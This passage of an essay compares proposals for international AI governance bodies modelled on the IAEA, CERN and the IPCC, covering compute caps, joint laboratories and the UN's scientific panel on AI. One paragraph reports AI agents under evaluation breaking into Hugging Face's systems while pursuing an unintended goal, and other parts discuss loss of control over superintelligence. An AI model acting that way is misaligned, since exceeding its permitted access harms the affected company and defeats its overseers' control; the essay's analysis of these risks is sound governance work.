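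An agency that shares AI technology would therefore have to consider how each recipient would use it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they can reduce the danger substantially. They are cautious about using their results to decide which country to help. They think reducing enmity may be better, since doing so never increases the risk in their model.

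### What would take the place of uranium

Chesterman acknowledged that nuclear energy uses specific materials and well-defined processes, while AI is a vague term for technology with a very wide range of uses. Critics made this point after OpenAI's leaders called for an agency like the IAEA in 2023. *International AI Institutions* reports that Kaushik and Korda compared indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the concept of nuclear fission. Stewart argued that inspectors could not safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material. He saw a better model in the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess whether a country's regulators are prepared for a nuclear programme.

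The usual reply is that inspectors could track AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would limit the number of operations developers can use to train a model. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. It would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

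The treaty would cover any cluster with the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Two ordinary AI servers can hold that many, so inspectors would have to track sites far smaller than a nuclear reactor.

An AI safeguards agency could reasonably track chips as the IAEA tracks uranium, as long as dangerous systems need many chips and inspectors can reliably check how they are used. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make so many chips unnecessary, and the 2025 draft acknowledges that new development methods could weaken the agreement.

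Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which collects case studies of several international bodies, recommends asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution fits best. Safeguards for AI would require a substitute for uranium, but some of the IAEA's other functions, such as setting standards, would not.

### Whether powerful states would let inspectors in

Drexel and Depp doubted that states would agree to such intense oversight even if the technical problems could be solved. The IAEA's record offers only limited reassurance, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty places its heaviest duties on states without nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would mainly need to restrain those leading in AI.

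Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, accepted this problem in the case of autonomous weapons. He expected some powerful states to refuse invasive monitoring, as the Soviet Union had in 1946. He therefore proposed allowing a few states to develop the weapons and giving security guarantees to those that did not. The privileged states would have a reason to stop the technology from spreading.

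The IAEA model might work for weapons that are dangerous mainly because of how many actors have them, but it would not protect anyone from a privileged state that lost control of a superintelligence.

MIRI's proposal would also constrain the leading countries. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve challenge inspections unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. This veto might persuade both to join, but it would weaken the inspections when suspicion was greatest.

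Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) argues that a limit on computing power would have to bind companies and individual researchers, so AI researchers studying enforcement should look beyond the IAEA and the agency that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. The article considers lessons from the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes individuals. But the United States and China have not joined that court, so it would struggle to reach many of the most important AI developers. Chesterman would instead hold states responsible for supervising the companies on their territory. This fits existing international law more easily, but depends on governments being willing to restrain their most successful companies.

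### Spreading the danger, and the time it takes

Civilian nuclear technology can help a state build a bomb, and Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that states receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons and eventually acquire them. One of these studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join, especially after India's 1974 nuclear test led most major suppliers to require membership in exchange for assistance. This evidence supports attaching conditions to assistance, but it does not show that the assistance was harmless.

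The problem may be worse for AI. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader shares technology that keeps the laggard within reach of transformative AI, which stops the leader from cheating. Letting the laggard use an AI system over the internet, without revealing how it works, would spread less knowledge, but the leader could cut off access once the laggard had fallen too far behind to race.

Sepasspour and Law objected that the IAEA took too long to become effective. Forty years passed between its founding and the Additional Protocol, and AI is developing much faster. A crisis can speed up agreement. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the Soviet Union was slow to raise the alarm, but by September states had adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. Chesterman expected states to accept similar duties soon after the first real AI emergency,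 if they had not done so already. This would be too late if the first emergency were an irreversible loss of control. MIRI's draft includes inspections from the start, but states would have to accept, in a single agreement, the kind of intrusion that the IAEA's members accepted over decades.

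## A joint research laboratory on the model of CERN

A joint laboratory on the model of CERN, the European particle-physics centre near Geneva, would have states do some AI research together. An agency like the IAEA would instead leave the research to countries and companies and send inspectors to check it. States would find a joint laboratory easier to accept than inspections, because they would pay a subscription and send scientists but would not have to open their own facilities. However, people have used the name "CERN for AI" for very different plans, and most of them would let the race between existing developers continue.

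### How CERN works

CERN is a treaty organisation, which its member states control through a council. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former head of the laboratory, described how it works in a chapter for Microsoft's collection of case studies. Each member sends two delegates to the council, typically a government official and a scientist. The council appoints a director-general, who may not take instructions from any government.

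Members have to agree unanimously to change the convention, admit a country or approve a major project. A two-thirds majority can in principle decide almost everything else, but delegates usually negotiate until they reach consensus. Recommendations from the finance committee also need the backing of members that together pay 70% of the contributions, so the many small contributors cannot outvote the few large ones.

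Each member's share of CERN's budget depends on its average national income over the previous three years, up to a maximum. Members pay their regular contributions in cash, and open bidding for contracts keeps costs down. ITER, the international fusion reactor project, relies mainly on contributions in kind. It split the production of some large components between suppliers in different countries, which raised costs and caused technical problems.

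CERN employs about 3,400 people, but more than 13,000 physicists from around the world use its facilities. They build many parts of the detectors at their home institutions and ship them to Geneva.

Particle physics suited this arrangement because the equipment was too expensive for any one European country. The Large Hadron Collider alone cost an estimated $4.75 billion to build (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, 2022). Results such as the mass of the Higgs boson also had little direct military or commercial value, so members lost little by publishing everything.

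CERN's twelve founding members hoped for practical benefits. Hoos and Irgens recall in *The European Commission is playing with words* that these countries considered nuclear physics essential to economic recovery and independence. But the convention excluded military work, and CERN's most valuable invention, the World Wide Web, was a by-product. Advanced AI is expensive, like particle physics, but its results can be very valuable to companies and armies.

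### One name for several aims

The idea was already circulating in 2017. *CERN for AI*, a reading list on the website of CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, begins with the report of a UN summit that June. In July the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for the idea in a New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat republished. Marcus thought AI was stuck. He argued that a machine that could really read would need to parse sentences, connect them with other knowledge and draw inferences, and that each of these problems could occupy a university laboratory for a lifetime. Companies had enough money, but he expected them to concentrate on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good.

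Marcus was wrong about what companies would do. They used deep learning, which he considered insufficient, to build language models that read far better than anything available in 2017. His argument about ownership has held up better, since a few firms now control the leading models.

Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted an open European effort. In his slides *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, he used self-driving cars to show why AI needed collaboration. A car has to react correctly when a child runs into the road, but this happens too rarely to supply enough real data. Developers could train cars in simulations, but no single team could build the realistic models of streets, weather and human movement that these would need. Slusallek's laboratory would offer researchers a transparent shared platform and exchange results with industry.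 He also gave the name "CERN for AI" to a planned EU project, Humane AI, which would have cost €100 million a year for ten years.

Fischer and Wenger (2019), of ETH Zurich, were mainly concerned about rivalry between great powers. They proposed a politically neutral hub that would do basic research, study the risks of AI, help develop norms and train young researchers. Any state could join, but they expected a smaller coalition to start the hub, and wanted members from several regions so that it would not look like one bloc's attempt to get ahead. The hub could report to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as the IAEA does. They suggested Switzerland as host because it was neutral, outside the EU and already home to many UN bodies. Switzerland had also worked to keep CERN's research civilian.

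CERN's neutrality has limits. It kept in touch with Eastern Bloc scientists during the Cold War, but its council decided to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus when their agreements expired in 2024. Fischer and Wenger's hub would let poorer members contribute in kind, which would make joining easier but could lead to some of the problems ITER has had.

Luke Kemp and others proposed a UN AI Research Organisation in 2019. According to *International AI Institutions*, it would mainly build AI in the public interest, for instance to help meet international targets. A secondary goal would be to conduct basic research on better AI techniques under the safest possible conditions.

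In *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), Charlotte Stix considered CERN and the Human Brain Project, a large EU research programme, as possible models for Europe. She proposed a central headquarters that would coordinate the work and provide shared resources more cheaply. Affiliated laboratories would do most of the research, so existing teams could stay where they were.

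Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford, had a more openly political aim. They wanted a Multilateral AI Research Institute to strengthen American leadership and to show that technology built on democratic values could compete with the tools of authoritarian states. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended such an institute, and they developed the idea in more detail. It would be based at an American university, with the National Science Foundation as its main government sponsor, and "like-minded" allies would help fund and govern it. They considered a facility on CERN's scale beyond the institute's scope.

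To support international collaboration, Zhang and colleagues cited a study of publications from 2010 to 2019 in which papers with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to be highly cited. This correlation does not show that collaboration improved the research, because strong teams may find foreign partners more easily.

The table compares these plans with Daniel Dewey's proposal for a single international project. A dash marks a detail missing from the summaries in *International AI Institutions*.

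| Design | Purpose | Members | Openness | Budget | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | A scientific breakthrough in machine reading | International | Results shared with the world | CERN's billions as the comparison | An alternative to their narrow research |
| Slusallek | AI that supports people | European researchers | Open platform | €100 million a year for ten years | Exchange of results |
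| Fischer and Wenger | Neutral research and less rivalry | Open to all states | Results shared with members | According to each state's means, partly in kind | Competes with them for talent |
| Kemp and others | AI in the public interest | A UN body | – | – | – |
| Stix | Large-scale European research | A headquarters and affiliated laboratories | – | Savings from shared resources | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Democratic values and American leadership | The United States and allies | Rules on research security | Joint government funding | Partnerships |
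| Dewey | Control of hazardous AI | One international project | Hazardous work stays inside | – | Excluded from hazardous work |

### Joining the race or replacing the racers

CERN's founders wanted European physicists to be able to compete with Americans, who were building large accelerators. CERN therefore added a competitor without requiring anyone else to stop. An extra competitor is harmless in physics, but in AI it could make an accident more likely.

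*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey 2015) starts from the assumption that every AI project might carry some risk of a sudden, uncontrollable rise in capability. Humanity's chance of survival then shrinks with each project until something ends the dangerous period. If each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Adding an eleventh project lowers the chance to 57%, and replacing all ten with a single project raises it to 95%.

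The last figure holds only if the single project ends the danger. If the project keeps building new systems that are just as risky, its own risk accumulates too. Dewey thought that international coordination or a powerful AI system that prevented others from causing a disaster might end the dangerous period.

Dewey's joint project would have a monopoly on hazardous AI, like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. One of the 2023 proposals, for a single AGI consortium, had the same basic design. Maintaining a monopoly requires finding and stopping everyone else, so this design faces all the difficulties of inspection and enforcement. Dewey admitted that such a project might be politically impossible.

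In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding a competitor can also increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1), µ = 2 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the risk is zero. A third team raises it to one third. But the risk returns to zero if the new laboratory also improves relations enough to lower every team's enmity to two thirds or less. Fischer and Wenger's hub might do this if the leading countries joined it. An institute that only one side's allies can join might increase enmity towards the other side.

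A laboratory could also reduce risk by making other projects safer. In the example of ten projects, adding the laboratory as an eleventh would lower the total risk if its safety research cut each project's risk, including its own, from 5% to 4%. The chance of survival would then be about 64%. This depends on the other developers using its findings, which they might not do if the precautions slowed them down.

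*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a "CERN for AI Safety" from a laboratory that works on public goods such as clean energy and medicine. A laboratory that only studied safety might add little risk. The paper also suggests that moving much of the most advanced development into one international institution could make that development easier to keep safe and secure. This benefit would come only if existing projects closed or merged.

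### Catching up with companies

CERN has never had to compete with companies for physicists or a market, because no company sells proton collisions. AI companies were already attracting leading researchers with high salaries, large datasets and plenty of computing power when Fischer and Wenger wrote in 2019. They hoped that good working conditions and a public mission would bring some of those researchers to their hub.

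The computing gap has since become very large. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a European laboratory would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Even at €10,000 each, far below their market price, the chips would cost €2 billion, twice the ten-year budget of the project Slusallek described. The laboratory would also have to replace its chips regularly, whereas a collider can remain useful for decades.

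CERN's governance could be too slow for an AI laboratory. Although members trust its management and have ordered only one major review of it, in the 1980s, every major project still needs unanimous approval. In AI, a competitor might release several new models while the delegates negotiated. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) makes the related argument that institutions are hard to change once governments have set them up. CERN has revised its convention only once. A founding treaty for an AI laboratory could easily commit it to a technique or publication policy that soon became outdated.

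These difficulties are most serious for a laboratory that wants to build the best general-purpose models. A public body could still develop tools for medicine, test companies' models or explore methods that companies neglect. Fischer and Wenger wanted their hub to work on alternatives to deep learning, which might not require the most chips. But companies will probably adopt any alternative that works.

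### Leaks and the loss of safety researchers

One of CERN's main benefits is that it spreads knowledge. Hoos and Irgens praise how scientists from all over Europe work there for a time and then take what they have learned home to their universities and companies. In a laboratory working on dangerous AI, visiting scientists could also take home methods that a government or company could use to build a rival system. A copied model file would be worse, because the recipient could use it immediately.

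The 2023 proposal for an AI Safety Project included internal reviews, divided access to information, and controls on who could use the models. These measures would slow leaks but would also limit the exchange that makes a joint laboratory attractive. Partners would have to decide which members could see what, and a country that helped pay for a model might object if it were denied access. For climate or medical research, the laboratory could often publish its results, as CERN does. It could also publish many safety methods, even if it kept the models it tested secret.

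*International AI Institutions* reports another objection, from Ho and others, that a joint safety laboratory might draw researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems. Researchers inside a company can notice a problem while a model is still in training and argue for a delay, whereas an outside laboratory might learn of the problem only after release, or not at all.

Researchers could spend a year at the laboratory and then return to their companies, as many of CERN's visitors return to their universities. This would keep expertise in the companies but make secrets harder to protect, since the same people would regularly move between competitors. The laboratory could reduce that risk by keeping a permanent staff and asking companies for access to their models, but it would then again be hiring people the companies need.

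It is also unclear what the laboratory's researchers would work on. Marcus admired CERN's tightly defined projects, such as the search for the Higgs boson. Kaushik and Korda doubted that a large government project could solve AI safety, because researchers disagree widely about what it means and how to achieve it. This objection applies more strongly to a single crash programme than to a laboratory whose many teams could pursue several approaches at once.

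### What exists in late 2026

No group of states has built a treaty-based AI laboratory comparable to CERN. The European Union has gone furthest in adopting the name. *A European Vision for AI*, by CLAIRE's founders Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, proposed a confederation of laboratories, and the CLAIRE network has campaigned for a "CERN for AI" since 2018. By October 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had a plan for a European AI Research Council that would follow CERN's approach, which Reddel and Pataki (2024) quote in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*. In February 2025 she told a summit in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI.

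The Commission has since applied the comparison to its AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres, and to AI for Science, which is mostly a set of research grants.

Hoos and Irgens argue that neither programme resembles CERN. In their view, CERN succeeded because a treaty gave it stable, long-term public funding and protected it from control by any company, country or organisation such as the Commission. It also had scientists on its governing body and brought people and equipment to one place. The gigafactories will be spread across Europe, and the grants will be available for only a few years. Hoos and Irgens have an interest in a strict definition because they have campaigned for their own version of the idea for years, but the differences they list are real.

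The gigafactories are mainly meant to give Europe its own computing power. AI for Science is closer to a proposal, described in SCNAT's *European institute for AI in science, recommend European science academies*, for an institute that would give researchers across Europe fair access to advanced computing. Neither programme is politically neutral in the way Fischer and Wenger intended, and neither would replace any of the companies competing to build advanced AI.

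European researchers are still proposing more ambitious designs. Pataki, Reddel and Juijn want one centre for staff and between one and five for computing. They would include partners outside the EU and give participating governments and businesses a share of the benefits. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory focused on trustworthy general-purpose AI and modelled partly on ARPA, the American defence research agency known for funding risky projects. The laboratory would give up some of CERN's independence from industry in the hope of moving faster.

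According to Anton Leicht (2026) in *The Moonshot*, the US government recently used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons, and cut off its allies without seriously considering the effect on them. His account makes the case for European independence more urgent. A European laboratory could offer some protection against such decisions even if its models were not the best. But if it bought 200,000 chips from Nvidia, an American company, it would still depend on American export policy.

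Outside the EU, Lab42 in Davos is closest to Fischer and Wenger's choice of location. Swissinfo quotes its advocate Pascal Kaufmann, who considers Switzerland a politically neutral place for responsible AI and hopes to discover the principle of intelligence instead of relying on ever more computing power. Marcus had a similar goal in 2017, but Lab42 is not owned by states. The American institute that Zhang and colleagues designed needed authorisation and money from Congress, and seems never to have been established.

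Governments have pursued the safety aim mostly through national institutes. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would collaborate on research, standards and testing. Chatham House has considered what a joint safety laboratory would need beyond such coordination, starting with its own data centres and high-performance computers. Brundage goes further in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* and imagines many countries and companies pooling their resources in a single civilian project. This is one of the current plans that would come closest to replacing the competing developers, provided that the companies stop their separate work when they join.

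## A scientific panel on the model of the IPCC

A scientific panel mostly needs experts with time to read, whereas a joint AI laboratory would need many chips and a way to keep dangerous research secret. Because the panel's findings would not come from any single government, they might help create the shared belief in danger that Dafoe had named as a condition for cooperation, if they were worrying enough.

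### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments decide whether the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change should write a report, and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. They also nominate possible authors. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), the elected bureau of the relevant working group chooses the authors, and may add experts whom no government nominated. It has to aim for a range of scientific views and a mix of authors from developed and developing countries.

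The authors rely mostly on peer-reviewed work and must set out any competing view that has significant scientific support. They use standard terms for uncertainty, based on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to review the first draft, and governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to review the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see which changes a government requested and whether they were made.

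In the last and most political step, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until they agree on it. The authors attend to make sure that every change still fits the full report (IPCC, 2024). Delegates then accept the full report without debating its wording. The authors may edit chapters that no longer match the summary, which gives delegates some indirect influence over text they never discussed.

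In *Governmental Approval*, Kari De Pryck argues that this step makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the findings. A government that has agreed to a sentence about rising seas will find it awkward to dispute that sentence at the next climate talks. But it also lets governments bargain over how scientists describe the evidence.

### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

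The chapter *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* opens with the IPCC's description of its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The IPCC's principles allow its reports to deal objectively with facts that bear on a particular policy. An AI panel that followed this rule could estimate how much a cap on computing power would slow AI development, what the cap would cost and how easily developers could evade it, but it could not tell states to adopt the cap.

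This line is hard to maintain, because someone has to decide which policies and risks to study. A panel that examined the drawbacks of pausing AI development but not those of continuing it would favour one side even if it recommended nothing. Governments already disagree about which risks to prioritise. Roberts and colleagues report that Britain emphasised long-term safety risks more, while the European Union focused on harms that AI was already causing.

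### From a French and Canadian panel to the Global Partnership on AI

In 2018, France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI modeled on the IPCC, and they published its mandate that December. The United States was the only G7 country to withhold support. Its officials argued that the panel would duplicate work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and worried that too much regulation would hamper innovation.

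The body began work in June 2020 with a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, and a different job. Its experts ran projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercial innovation, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. It had 15 founding members, including the United States. The Trump administration had changed its mind about joining that May, when it presented the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of technology.

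China never joined the partnership. The members could still share good practice, but without China the partnership could not give the two leading AI powers a common account of the risks, which was the main reason to copy the IPCC. France and Canada had gained American support for a body that no longer did what they had first proposed. Roberts and colleagues found that the partnership had made little progress towards agreement on meaningful governance, even with its narrow membership. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI programme.

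### Two designs from 2018 and 2019

In 2018, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, argued for an intergovernmental panel. According to *International AI Institutions*, he wanted a large group of experts from around the world to inform talks between states and prepare the way for global governance of AI.

Luke Kemp and others, who proposed the UN AI Research Organisation in 2019, designed a panel in more detail. It would measure and forecast progress in AI, and track how people used the technology and what effects it had. It would publish a broad assessment every three years, and quick reports on urgent issues.

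The quick reports are the more important part of this plan. By one estimate, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over three years, that pace would make the tasks about 35 to 512 times longer. Governments that had only the last full assessment would often be reading about systems no longer in use.

Kemp's panel would also have to forecast, which is harder for AI than for the climate. Climate scientists can calculate how much warming a given path of emissions would cause, but the relationship between spending on chips and, say, the ability to design a virus is not as well understood.

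### Whether the science is ready

Roberts objected that AI governance was too immature for a body like the IPCC, since the IPCC had followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. Those assessments gave climate scientists agreed methods and gave governments some practice in using the results. AI had nothing comparable, and researchers agreed less about some of its risks.

This is a good reason to expect a weaker panel at first, but it doesn't justify waiting, because two decades of preparation from 2018 would have ended in 2038. An early panel can also do some of the preparatory work itself, by settling definitions and identifying gaps in the evidence. Roberts and colleagues wanted an authoritative source of expert information, but they doubted that a new UN body was viable. They suggested the OECD as a stopgap, perhaps with a mandate from the more representative G20,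 and admitted that some states might ignore an organisation made up mainly of European countries.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and others raised the separate problem that researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need. Climate researchers, by contrast, have rich data and understand the main physical mechanisms. Scientists in any country can check the world's temperature records, but they can examine an AI company's unreleased model or internal safety tests only if the company agrees.

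Bak-Coleman and others hoped that a panel would have enough standing to persuade companies to share important data. Geoff Mulgan and others proposed a global observatory that would gather some of the evidence itself, through a standard database of AI incidents and a register of the most important systems. Persuasion may work when a company has little to hide or wants a good reputation, but it is least likely to work when the data would embarrass the company or help a competitor. Governments may need that data most. A duty to report incidents would be more reliable, but governments would have to create it by law.

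Experts also disagree about risks that have not yet appeared. Ho and others, who proposed a Commission on Frontier AI in 2023, conceded that it would struggle to study such risks and that politics might interfere with its work. *International AI Institutions* warns that without decisive evidence, a panel might cause more disputes among researchers than it settled.

The IPCC's rules offer a partial answer, because they require authors to report serious disagreements. It would be useful for governments to know that experts agreed on what current systems had done but disagreed about what the next ones would do. Such a report would probably not create the shared belief in danger that Dafoe had in mind, though, because a state that wanted to keep racing could cite the more optimistic experts.

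### How slow the IPCC can be

The IPCC's current cycle shows how its timetable could go wrong. In *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), Bomzan reports that the panel selected authors in August 2025 and that governments were considering four schedules for the three main reports. The fastest would deliver the last report in September 2028, just over three years after the selection, and the slowest in July 2029.

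Governments could not agree on any of these schedules when they met in Ethiopia in October 2026. Some wanted all three reports in time for a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement in 2028. Others thought this would rush the work and politicise the science. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), the Ethiopian meeting was the sixth in a row at which countries failed to settle both the timetable and the budget. In December they agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable again.

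A panel on AI could avoid some of this delay by publishing on fixed dates. It could also write shorter reports and leave governments out of the final approval, as the two existing panels have done.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, backed a report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contributed to each full report, and Bengio's team published shorter updates between the two. The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk.

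The British government provides the secretariat. Some 30 countries, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, nominated experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Governments do not negotiate the summary line by line, which is partly why the writers can produce a long report in about a year. The report also covers less than a general panel would, since it deals mainly with the risks of general-purpose AI and only briefly with the benefits.

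This work partly answers Roberts's objection about missing predecessors. When the UN set up its own panel, the members could draw on two years of international assessments, and they cited both the 2026 report and the October update.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began as a recommendation from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they must write a summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they may add short briefs on particular subjects. The panel may not cover military AI.

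The Assembly adopted these terms in August 2025 without a vote, but it voted on the panel's members in February 2026. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), 117 countries voted for the list, including China, Russia and America's European allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Two American and two Chinese experts nevertheless sit on the panel, and Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Bengio's two roles make it easier for the panel to build on the safety report, but also make the two assessments less independent of each other.

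The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that science could not guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, would follow their instructions. It also listed questions it could not yet answer confidently, including AI's effect on jobs and how far AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. The panel described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act.

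In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, on 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a second publication, a brief on the incident. The brief found that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty about one as proof of safety.

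The panel's brief is close to the quick report that Kemp and others had wanted in 2019, and it shows that an official panel can respond to a new danger in months. However, the panel released the brief unedited, and working so quickly left little time for the outside review that gives IPCC reports much of their authority.

### What the UN panel gives up

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of authors | Elected bureaux choose them, partly from government nominees | The General Assembly appoints 40 people from the Secretary-General's list |
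| Final say on the summary | Governments, line by line | The members, by broad consensus |
| Review | Experts first, then governments and experts | Wider consultation with outside experts after the preliminary report |
| Timing | Several years for each cycle | One report a year, plus briefs |
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and ways to limit warming | Non-military AI |

The panel wrote its preliminary report in three months. The IPCC's two main rounds of review would by themselves have taken about sixteen weeks.

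Governments have more influence over who sits on the UN panel than over who writes for the IPCC, but less over the content of its reports. No country can delay or soften a finding about its own companies. The drawback is that no country has agreed to the findings. The American government, which voted against appointing the panel's members, has little reason to feel bound by their conclusions. The IPCC's slow procedure exists partly to keep governments from disregarding findings in this way.

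Regional balance has a similar drawback. The preliminary report estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and that China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Under the limit on nationality, their citizens can fill only four of the 40 seats. The limit makes the panel more credible to the rest of the world, but leaves few seats for people from the countries where most of the evidence is. The members cannot make up for this by demanding company data, because their mandate is to analyse existing research.

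The ban on military subjects probably made the panel easier to accept. It also prevents the members from assessing the sudden shifts in military power that led some early scholars to call for international agreements.

The panel is independent of governments, but not necessarily of the AI industry. It relies partly on voluntary contributions, which so far have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British news site Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they matter more than they would at the IPCC because no government or outside reviewer has to approve the panel's text.

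The panel's future is also less secure. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel in the session that opens that September. In November 2026 a committee of the Assembly considered a draft resolution on AI governance, written by Russia, that expressed support for the panel. The committee approved it by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). European states had voted for the panel's members in February, so they may have objected more to the draft than to the panel.

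## One AI organisation or many

An inspectorate, a joint laboratory and a scientific panel would each do a different job, and states could found them separately or combine them in one organisation. Between 2018 and 2021 researchers disagreed about which arrangement would work better. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defined centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates AI. Trade is highly centralised because most of its rules come under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental policy is much less centralised, with hundreds of agreements that each have their own members and meetings.

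### An organisation that starts informally

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018) contains one of the first proposals for a single body, an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would host discussions and set standards. The proposal covered every kind of AI, from self-driving cars to automated surveillance.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted an international AI organisation mainly because of the problems caused by clashing national rules. If one country required a company to keep a record of every medical decision its AI makes, and another required it to delete such records, the company could not run the same product in both. Governments also have limited ability, and often limited will, to control how their rules affect people abroad. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected clashes to be much harder to remove once each government had committed to its own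 law, so they wanted the organisation to start work before national policies diverged.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith were less sure how binding the organisation's rules should be. They used a definition under which law is "harder" if it is more precise, obliges states more strictly and gives a third party more power to interpret and enforce it. They thought strong oversight would probably be indispensable in the long run, because violations would be difficult to detect and a state that broke the rules might gain a great deal of power. But states would not soon hand decisions about national security to a new body, and nobody yet knew which problems most needed rules. Soft law is quicker to agree on and easier to change. They therefore proposed that the organisation begin as an informal group of states that issued recommendations and standards, and said it could become more formal later.

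Some early scholars cited the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which gradually turned into the WTO, as a precedent for a loose arrangement becoming a formal organisation. They added that some informal bodies work well without ever hardening, such as the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on common standards. These examples are less reassuring for advanced AI, because the states with the most to gain from breaking a rule would have to consent before it became binding. Until then, members may do little to apply it, as happened with most members and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

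In their 2020 revision of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith added that a neutral country should host the organisation, to reduce opportunities for political conflict. They also now doubted that the organisation had to be new. In 2018 they had seen almost no discussion of how to organise AI policy internationally. By 2020 the OECD had an AI observatory, UNESCO was working on its recommendation, and the French and Canadian panel was becoming the Global Partnership on AI. There was also a roundtable in Dubai, which might suit countries that disliked Western venues. They thought any of these might take the lead, which would make another body counterproductive, although the OECD would first have to find a way to represent non-member countries.

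### A coordinator at the UN

In advice to the UN in February 2019 (*UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*), Kemp, Cihon and other researchers at Cambridge and Oxford proposed a group of UN-linked bodies, including a research organisation and a scientific panel. A coordinator would steer the AI work of existing organisations, such as the UN's shipping agency, and start negotiations on treaties for neglected subjects, including surveillance and cyberwarfare.

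They modelled the coordinator on the UN Environment Programme, which tries to coordinate environmental agreements and helped bring about the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. They took their voting rules from the International Labour Organization (ILO), where representatives of employers and workers vote alongside governments, so groups other than states would also vote on AI policy.

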